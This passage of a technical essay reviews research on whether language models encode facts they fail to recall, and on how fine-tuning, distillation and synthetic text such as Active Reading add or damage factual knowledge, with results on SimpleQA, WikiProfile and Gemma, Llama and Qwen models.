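| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts in WikiProfile, and GPT-5 encodes 95%. The share of all facts that a model encodes but cannot directly recall is 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With thinking, these shares drop to 11% and 12%. Most of the facts that the two models get wrong are therefore ones they encode.

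*Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research (Calderon and Yona, 2026), reports that in models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but does not know directly, compared with only 5–15% of the facts it does not encode (the upper end is 20% in the paper's text). This difference suggests that the encoding questions do identify stored facts, but it is not conclusive, because the facts that a model fails to encode are probably also harder to work out.

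### How strict definitions widen the gap

A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two questions, but it passes the recall test only if it succeeds on all four. This makes the gap between encoding and recall look wider than it would on a test like SimpleQA, where each question appears once and in one direction. GPT-5 directly recalls about 65% of its encoded facts when all four questions count, and 82.9% when only the direct questions do. About half of its recall gap therefore comes from having to answer the reverse questions too.

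The choice of a 0.5 pass mark matters less. When Calderon and colleagues raised it as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking recovered more than 10% of them.

### Recall also improves with size

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. Calderon made a stronger claim about larger models and more data in an interview for *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026), saying that "if the facts are already encoded, neither helps".

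The study's own figures suggest otherwise. Dividing direct recall by encoding gives the share of encoded facts that a model can recall without thinking:

| Model | Facts encoded (%) | Share of encoded facts recalled directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 47 |

The 27B model recalls a far larger share of the facts it encodes than the 1B model does. This comparison probably understates the improvement, since a small model encodes mostly well-known facts, which are easier to recall. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in larger models only because those models encode so many more facts. Pretraining a larger model may therefore raise scores both by adding new facts and by improving recall of facts that a smaller model also encodes.

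Recall also drops more than encoding for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalls 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones, a gap of 21 points. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text, but the result fits the experiments on invented biographies, since rare facts are less likely to appear in varied wording.

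### Hidden knowledge

WikiProfile looks only at what models write. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looks for facts that can be detected in a model's internal state but don't appear in its answers, and calls them hidden knowledge.

They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers, pair every right one with every wrong one, and let some method score them all. The degree of knowledge is

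*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A *K* of 1 means perfect knowledge according to that scoring method. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. An internal method may use the numbers computed inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether an answer is right. They trained it on other questions, so it could not learn the tested facts.

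One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three of the eight pairs in the correct order, so *K* was 0.375. Ranking them by the probe's scores put all eight in the correct order.

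The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, though the model had never produced it.

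*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, whose training text is public, to check what a model had been trained on. For rare facts, probes could separate right from wrong answers 84% of the time, but the model expressed the facts only 54% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues interpret the difference as a failure to retrieve the facts.

However, the gap between the two figures shrinks when each is measured from a baseline. On events after OLMo 2's release, which the model cannot have learned, probes still scored roughly 51–64% and the model chose the right option in 33–44% of cases. The rare subjects in this study appeared exactly once in the training text, and experiments with invented facts suggest that a model learns little from a single exposure. The probes may therefore be responding partly to how plausible an answer sounds.

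*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) raises the related objection that a model's internal signals of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this problem by ranking answers to the same question, since a probe that only detects uncertainty would not rank the right company above the wrong one. But they used a single wording of each question, so their results do not show whether the ranking would hold if the questions were reworded.

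### Recognition and guessing

A model may recognise facts that it can no longer recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a specialised subject and measured its general knowledge before and after. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, dropped from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that a model whose recall score drops may not have lost the facts.

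Multiple-choice scores can also overstate or understate what a model knows. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and Ye and colleagues' results for events that happened after training show that an educated guess does better. But *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes consistently identified the right option more often than the models chose it.

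### Hard cases

A model that never gives the right answer in 128 attempts at the same question has failed to recall the fact, but it may still encode it. If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, the chance of 128 misses is (1 − *p*)¹²⁸. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 28%, so 128 misses would not be surprising. The chance falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 2.3%.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found questions that models had missed in all 128 attempts, then trained the models with RL on other questions. Afterwards, the models answered 6–13% of the missed questions correctly on the first attempt. The training had not supplied the answers, because the researchers had removed any test question that shared a fact with the training questions. Some of the new answers may be lucky guesses, but 128 misses do not prove that a fact is absent from a model.

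A model may also be able to recall a fact in only one direction. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. But when the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models in the WikiProfile study. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

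That conclusion is plausible, but recognition is weak evidence for it. In the Love and Money example, one of the four options for the reverse question is Friends Again, which a model can easily rule out because the question mentions it. Recall depends on the question as well as the fact, and this affects a SimpleQA score. If a model can name the bassist but not the band, it would get credit on SimpleQA only if the question asked for the bassist.

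A model that has stored only the decade in which an album came out has a 10% chance of guessing the year, and SimpleQA scores a lucky guess the same as a recalled answer. Asking the question eight times exposes guesses that vary, because a model with a 10% chance each time would get at least five of eight right on only about one in 2,300 questions. But if the model gives the same year every time, its lucky guesses look exactly like recall. The reverse questions in WikiProfile check for this better, since a model that merely tends to answer 1994 cannot use that year to name the album.

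A model that has narrowed a year from 100 possibilities to 10 has about 3.3 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify it, or half the information. Asking whether the model knows the year may therefore be misleading.

A model can also infer an answer it hasn't stored from other facts it knows, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there where new bands played. WikiProfile classifies this as inference without encoding, and it accounts for about 1% of the facts or less in the strongest models. Some of these could be stored facts that both encoding questions missed.

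Inference probably plays a small part on SimpleQA Verified too. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with thinking on and off. If thinking mainly helped models to infer answers, it should have helped most on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. The results showed no sign of this, but fewer than 100 of the 1,000 questions carry those labels, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

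### Hints in the encoding test

The background text in WikiProfile's encoding questions has a median length of 100 words. It never contains the answer, but it may help a model guess the answer. For example, a passage about a 1980s Glasgow rock band considerably narrows the choice of bassists. A model that partly guessed the bassist's name would then appear to encode the fact.

Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model in the study, received the same background as the others and passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, which suggests that most of the answers are not obvious from the text. But a larger model can make better use of hints, so they may have helped GPT-5 more.

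*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller hint by giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer, often just a few letters, and letting them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made the models less accurate.

The first token of an answer also carries information, so a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each model both a correct and an incorrect start, such as "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two starts about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct start was not among its leading candidates.

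The models were more confident when continuing the correct start than the other one in 60–67% of cases. If the hint merely supplied information, they should have been equally confident with both, and this share should have been about 50%. If a model recognises the correct start in a share *r* of cases and favours either start at random in the rest, then *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 lies between 0.60 and 0.67, so *r* lies between 0.20 and 0.34. On these hard questions, a hint therefore seems to bring back a stored fact in some cases and to help the model guess in many others.

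A hundred words of background contain far more information than one token, so the true encoding rates are probably somewhat below 95–98%. Researchers could measure this effect by asking models the encoding questions about events that happened after their training, as Ye and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions.

### Wikipedia facts and SimpleQA facts

It is also doubtful whether the WikiProfile figures apply to SimpleQA. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that even small models were likely to encode, and describe the facts as relatively prominent. All of them come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which other websites often repeat.

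Most SimpleQA questions also have a Wikipedia source, but OpenAI selected them for difficulty. For example, the date an album was certified gold probably appears deep in an article and in few other places. A model could encode 95% of the facts in WikiProfile but a much smaller share of those in SimpleQA.

There is some evidence that models fail to recall facts they have stored on SimpleQA questions too. *Thinking to Recall* also measured pass@*k* on SimpleQA Verified, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, with *k* up to 100. Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B at some values of *k*. If the models could already recall every fact they had stored without thinking, thinking should have added little.

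However, pass@*k* also counts lucky guesses as correct. A model that knows only the decade of an event will almost certainly hit the right year in 100 varied guesses. The result therefore suggests that models encode some SimpleQA facts they do not normally recall, but it does not show how many.

### How a score can rise without new facts

For a test with one question per fact, the score is roughly

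score = *E* × *R* × *S* + *G*

*E* is the share of facts that the model encodes, *R* is the share of those facts that it recalls when asked, and *S* is the share of recalled facts that it states. *G* is what the model gains from lucky guesses and inference. The claim that post-training adds no facts is only about *E*, but SimpleQA measures the whole sum.

On WikiProfile, GPT-5's *E* is 95.3%, and *S* is in effect 1 because the study leaves out refusals. Without thinking, *R* is about 65%, and the model knows 61.6% of the facts. With thinking, *R* rises to about 87%, and the model knows 83.1% before counting inference, a gain of 21.5 points from the same stored facts. Training that improves recall could in principle have the same effect, and a change in how readily a model declines to answer would alter *S*.

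*E* also limits these gains, because a model that learns no new facts cannot score above *E* except by guessing or inference. Suppose a model scores 55% on SimpleQA Verified. Better recall and fewer refusals could raise its score by up to 35 points if it encodes 90% of the answers, but by only 5 if it encodes 60%, and any larger improvement would require new facts. WikiProfile puts *E* close to 100% for the strongest models on prominent facts, but does not show which case is closer to the truth for the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

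## Adding facts by fine-tuning and distillation

The most direct way to add a fact after pretraining is to train the model on a question and its answer. This supervised fine-tuning can teach the model new facts, but it works slowly and often makes the model worse at recalling old ones. Distillation from a stronger model adds facts only if the teacher's output contains them, and solutions to math problems rarely contain the facts that SimpleQA tests.

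### Training on questions a model cannot answer

The standard view that fine-tuning adds few facts relies heavily on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions generated from the Wikidata database, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is.

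First they had to find out which answers the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

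| Category | 10 most-probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all right | any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | some right | any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | none right | some right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the expected answer, Hubbard County. Several American towns are named Benedict, so some of the "unknown" questions may just be ambiguous.

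Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. The model learned to answer the unknown questions much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the training data. By then it answered most of the known training questions correctly, but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned every answer in the training set, so fine-tuning can store new facts if it continues long enough.

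However, test accuracy dropped as the model learned the unknown answers. The researchers summarised the relationship with a linear formula, which accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* and *U* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown questions, respectively, that the model has learned to answer. If half of the training questions are unknown and the model learns them all, the formula predicts a loss of about 4.2 points. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model became worse at recalling facts it could previously recall. Accuracy also dropped on seven types of question that the training set did not include.

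When the model trained only on unknown questions, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Fine-tuning also improved recall of facts the model already had. Training on "maybe known" questions gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, while training on highly known ones gave 40.5%. The gain came mostly from other "maybe known" facts, where accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. But no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

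*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. The researchers sorted questions in the same way, trained the model only on the "maybe known" ones, and then sorted all the questions again. About 31% of the weakly known questions moved to a higher category, compared with only 3.4% of the unknown ones, and 21% of the highly known ones moved to a lower category. Some of this movement is noise, because repeating the test without training also shifts some questions.

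Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred some of the unknown facts from others. It seems at least as likely that the model already contained these facts, because 170 misses do not prove that a fact is absent.

Gekhman and colleagues presented each new fact as one question with one answer, and counted it as learned when the model could answer that same question. Experiments on invented biographies had already shown that a model needs varied wording to store a fact in a form it can use. Slow learning from a single wording is therefore limited evidence for the standard view, because it doesn't show how much a model could learn after pretraining from more varied text.

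### How new facts damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues studied this damage in their small models trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on a subset of the old people caused no such damage.

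Part of the problem is that models make confident wrong predictions about people they have never encountered. Fine-tuning has to correct this overconfidence before it can teach the new facts, and it disturbs the old ones while doing so. The models' attention patterns hardly changed as recall of the old facts collapsed, and a tiny network without attention layers behaved the same way. This suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where the models store facts about individuals.

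Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with newer open models and looked for a remedy. They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown questions, then tested it on other highly known questions held out of training. In the main example, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out questions reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown answers. Accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers left out the unknown questions.

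They also tried training only some of the weights.

| What they trained | Unknown questions learned (%) | Held-out facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known questions only | none in the training data | 95.8 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost no new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. This agrees with what Zucchet and colleagues found. A developer who wants only to change how a model responds can easily protect its factual score by freezing the feed-forward layers.

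To add facts without losing others, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model's teacher is an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one pass on known questions only, saved a frozen copy, and then continued on all the questions with the loss

loss = loss on the answers + *λ* · D(copy ‖ model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's token probabilities and the model's, and *λ* was 1. The second term penalises the model for changing its predictions, so it learns the new answers while changing its other predictions as little as possible. The drop on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights instead worked much less well.

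The problem also occurs with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. With standard training, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below where it started, so most of the drop reversed an earlier gain. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak.

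### Why similar names interfere

A lack of space does not seem to explain why the model forgets old facts when it learns new ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a mix of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million new facts, accuracy on old ones fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 points when they were codes. If space were the problem, both kinds of name should have caused similar losses. The model also had plenty of space. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need less than 8 million bits, while the model can hold 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter.

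The researchers explain the difference with a simple model of memory. Suppose that the network represents each subject *x* as a vector *k*ₓ and each answer *y* as a vector *u*ᵧ, and stores its facts in a matrix

*W* = Σ *u*(answer of *x*) *k*ₓᵀ

The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is then *u*ᵧᵀ *W k*ₓ, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by about

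*η* · ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*ₐ − *ū*⟩ · ⟨*k*ⱼ, *k*ₕ⟩

where *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector under the network's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random code has a less similar vector and disturbs Milan less.

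With *M* new facts, many of the disturbances cancel out, and their typical combined size grows as √(*M* × average squared similarity). The model forgets an old fact when the combined disturbance exceeds the right answer's original lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

In another test, the researchers replaced parts of 10,000 realistic names with random characters. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points for fully realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 points for the two mixed kinds, and 2.1 points for purely random codes. The drop was larger for the kinds of names whose internal representations in the model were more similar to those of real city names.

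If this account is right, fine-tuning should do the most harm to facts that a model can only just recall, because their margins are small. The obscure facts tested by SimpleQA probably fall into that group. The held-out questions in this study were all highly known, so the 15-point drop may understate the risk to a SimpleQA score. However, Kaplan and colleagues note that some of the lost answers may still be in the weights, and that training may have damaged only the model's ability to recall them.

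### What a teacher can pass on

Developers use the word "distillation" for several practices, which differ in the facts they can carry.

| What the student trains on | Facts it can acquire |
|---|---|
| The teacher's reasoning on mathematics and code | The few that come up in the solutions |
| The teacher's probabilities for the next token in ordinary text | Those the text mentions or leads up to, if the teacher is fairly sure of them |
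| A large body of factual text written by the teacher | Those in the text, whether they come from the teacher's memory or from documents it was given |

Fine-tuning and distillation both change the probability of particular tokens after particular text. A solution to a geometry problem does not mention when *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, so training on that solution does not make the student more likely to give the date, even if the teacher can give it correctly.

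DeepSeek produced the best-known models distilled from a reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with large-scale RL, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 selected samples of R1's output. Even if a student model learned ten new obscure facts from every sample, it would gain only 8 million facts. If SimpleQA draws on a pool of a billion facts, the student's score would rise by less than one point. In practice, most facts in such samples are common ones, and a model rarely retains a fact it has seen only once.

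The student's size also limits how much knowledge it can store. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the smaller of its two Llama students has 8 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, the student can store about 1% as much as the teacher, however good the distillation is.

### Models distilled from R1

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four models distilled from R1, along with the models DeepSeek had built them from. TriviaQA is the easier of the two tests, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

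| Original model | SimpleQA, original | SimpleQA, distilled | TriviaQA, original | TriviaQA, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

R1 itself scored 28.5% on SimpleQA in the same study. If distillation had transferred R1's facts to its four student models, their scores should have risen towards that figure. Instead, three fell by 2.3 to 5.0 points, and the fourth hardly changed. Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba distilled from one of its larger models, also dropped from 7.8% to 5.2%.

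The two models in each pair have the same size and pretraining, so comparing them is a good way to judge whether distillation added facts. The comparison is less useful for explaining the drops, because the distilled models also think before they answer. Yao and colleagues found that these models often repeated the same flawed reasoning or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that comparisons of this kind change data, rewards and optimisation at the same time.

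Another possible objection is that the original models were mostly base models, which answer in a different style. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the models distilled from R1 with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama. The distilled models still gave far more false answers on three other tests. Much of the loss is probably in recall rather than stored knowledge, since training on solutions to mathematics problems seems unlikely to erase a quarter of the trivia that Llama 3.1 8B could answer.

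In mathematics, distillation can pass on something new. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared a model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with one they distilled themselves, using only solutions to problems that the original model could already solve at least occasionally. Both distilled models got more problems right on the first attempt, but only DeepSeek's also clearly increased the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge in R1's solutions, though DeepSeek's model also had much more training data, which may have contributed. Either way, the knowledge in question is mathematical, and R1's solutions contain a lot of it.

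### Distilling token probabilities

A teacher can also process the same ordinary text as the student and give a probability for every possible next token. Google pretrained its Gemma 3 models this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the student on 256 candidates for each token, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities.

After "the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award went to", the text supplies one name, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other names are plausible. But a teacher that doesn't know the fact weakens the lesson. Let *s* be the student's probability for the correct token and *t* the teacher's. Ordinary training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − *s*. If the teacher's probabilities get a weight of *α* in the loss and the text gets the rest, the push becomes

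(1 − *α*)(1 − *s*) + *α*(*t* − *s*) = 1 − *s* − *α*(1 − *t*)

When a student gives the right name a probability of 0.01, ordinary training pushes it toward that name with a strength of 0.99. With distillation at *α* = 0.5, the push is about 0.97 if the teacher gives the name a probability of 95%, but only 0.54 if the teacher gives it 10%.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of distillation while holding the student's size and training text fixed. The students had 1 billion parameters and the OLMo 2 design, and their teachers were finished OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others started from a model that had already processed 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion from the same mixture.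 The second case represents mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues to predict tokens, but on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text.

For students starting from scratch, a moderate weight on the teacher improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training it improved reasoning but lowered factual recall, whichever teacher the researchers used. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter teacher, with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of reasoning:

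| Student | GSM8K | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training, text only | 40.4 | 56.7 | 8.7 |
| After mid-training, with teacher | 57.8 | 53.9 | 8.4 |
| After post-training, text only | 67.0 | 53.3 | 7.5 |
| After post-training, with teacher | 76.2 | 51.9 | 8.1 |

To explain the change between stages, He and colleagues sorted facts by how uncertain the teacher was about them. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. Most of the facts left to learn in mid-training are therefore ones the teacher is very uncertain about. For those facts, they found that distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as ordinary training did, much as in the example above.

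The remedy was to use the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where its predictions were most confident and to train normally on the rest. This raised the GSM8K score after mid-training to 69.7% and kept most of the factual recall.

The SimpleQA differences in this experiment are all smaller than 1.5 points, so in a model of this size the teacher neither added nor removed many obscure facts. The scores are not comparable with those for R1's students. A model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to really know more than Llama 3.1 8B, so the two studies probably prompted or graded their models differently.

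This table shows results from the same technique at commercial scale, in Gemma 3. All the Gemma 3 models listed learned from a teacher model during pretraining, but Gemma 2 27B, from the previous generation, did not. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | SimpleQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 4.0 | 75.6 |
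| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 6.3 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 10.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | slightly fewer than Gemma 3 27B | 9.2 | 55.6 |

Between the two generations, the 27-billion-parameter model gained 33 points in mathematics and less than one point on SimpleQA. The new 4-billion-parameter model beat the old 27-billion-parameter one by 20 points in mathematics but scored less than half as much on SimpleQA. One would expect this pattern if good teaching can make up for size in mathematics but not in factual recall.

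This comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. The larger Gemma 3 models also trained on more text, the two generations differ in post-training as well as in their use of a teacher, and Google DeepMind released no undistilled Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining similar to Gemma 3's and reports a rise from 20.8% to 89.2% on a mathematics exam, but its main results do not include SimpleQA, so it does not help settle the question.

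### Training on synthetic text

If a teacher model writes text full of facts, a student model can learn them as it would from any other text. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known models trained on synthetic text, but teaching facts was not the text's main purpose. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that Microsoft generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material from 20,000 chosen topics to teach phi-1.5 common sense and general knowledge. Phi-4, a later model with 14 billion parameters, used synthetic data throughout its training. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) states that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, and that Phi-4 surpasses GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions.

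Phi-4 has no undistilled version to compare it with. But Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* that the Phi models do poorly on factual knowledge, which their developers had not tried to teach. Lin's team at Meta instead tried to teach a model as many facts as possible.

The Active Reading method has two steps. A model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, putting its events on a timeline, quizzing itself or linking it to related facts. It then applies each strategy to the document, and the text it writes becomes training data. In one version, the researchers told the model what kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition, so that it would focus on obscure details.

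The first experiment used the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on either the source articles or about 4 billion words of text generated from them, and was then asked the questions without the articles.

| Training text | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4 |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
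| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading, general version | 63.3 |
| Active Reading, trivia version | 66.3 |

The original model scored 65.9% when given the relevant article in its prompt, so training with Active Reading let the model roughly match that accuracy without the article.

Lin and colleagues checked whether some methods worked less well because their text left out more of the answers. On a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered the most, yet the model learned less from them than from Active Reading. The Active Reading text was less repetitive, which the researchers think is why it worked better. The experiments on invented biographies support this explanation, since varying the wording had a large effect there too.

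The facts in this experiment came from Wikipedia, and no stronger teacher was necessary. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% when trained on text it had written itself, but only 62.3% when trained on text from a 70-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter student scored higher, reaching 71.5% with the smaller model's text.

### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

The articles behind these questions make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles to the training data, the model's accuracy on the same questions fell sharply. Its wrong answers were still plausible. In a related run, for example, it said that Geoffrey Hinton received the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but he won it in another year.

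The researchers restored the accuracy by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. In the largest of these trials, 2.5% of the training steps used text about the tested articles, and the rest were split evenly between text about Wikipedia in general and ordinary pretraining data. It is not known why the ordinary text helps the model learn new facts. It may restore abilities that the high learning rate had damaged, or it may make new facts easier for the model to learn.

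The final model, WikiExpert-8B, is Llama 3.1 8B trained on four passes over 2 trillion tokens, for a total of 8 trillion. Half of the 2 trillion was generated by applying Active Reading to 6 million Wikipedia articles, and the other half was ordinary pretraining text. The tested articles got no extra weight.

WikiExpert-8B scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3% for the original model. It beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama (17.1%) and came close to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%). Accuracy rose much less on easier tests, from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA and from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions.

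Lin and colleagues compared WikiExpert with the model it started from, so the gain reflects both the synthetic text and 4 trillion tokens of additional training on ordinary text. But more ordinary training alone probably would not have tripled the SimpleQA score, because even Llama's 405-billion-parameter version, with 50 times as many weights, scores only a little over twice as high as the 8-billion one.

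The result also shows how much harder it is to learn a whole encyclopedia than a few thousand articles. WikiExpert answered at most 29% of the questions with a Wikipedia source, even if all its correct answers were to those questions, compared with 66% in the first experiment. The most likely reason is that the final run no longer gave the tested articles extra training. In the largest trial before it, each tested article received roughly 50 times as much training as an average Wikipedia article, assuming that the general Wikipedia text was spread evenly. Limited capacity may also have begun to hurt recall, because Wikipedia would take up a large part of what 8 billion parameters can hold.

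### Post-training or more pretraining

Whether WikiExpert is a counterexample to the claim that post-training adds no facts depends on what counts as post-training. The run of 8 trillion tokens came after Llama's original pretraining, so it is post-training by timing, but it otherwise resembles pretraining. The model learned to predict the next token of documents, half of the data was ordinary pretraining text, and the total was twice what Google used to pretrain Gemma 3 4B. Lin and colleagues describe the run as pretraining scale and suggest using the method for pretraining or mid-training.

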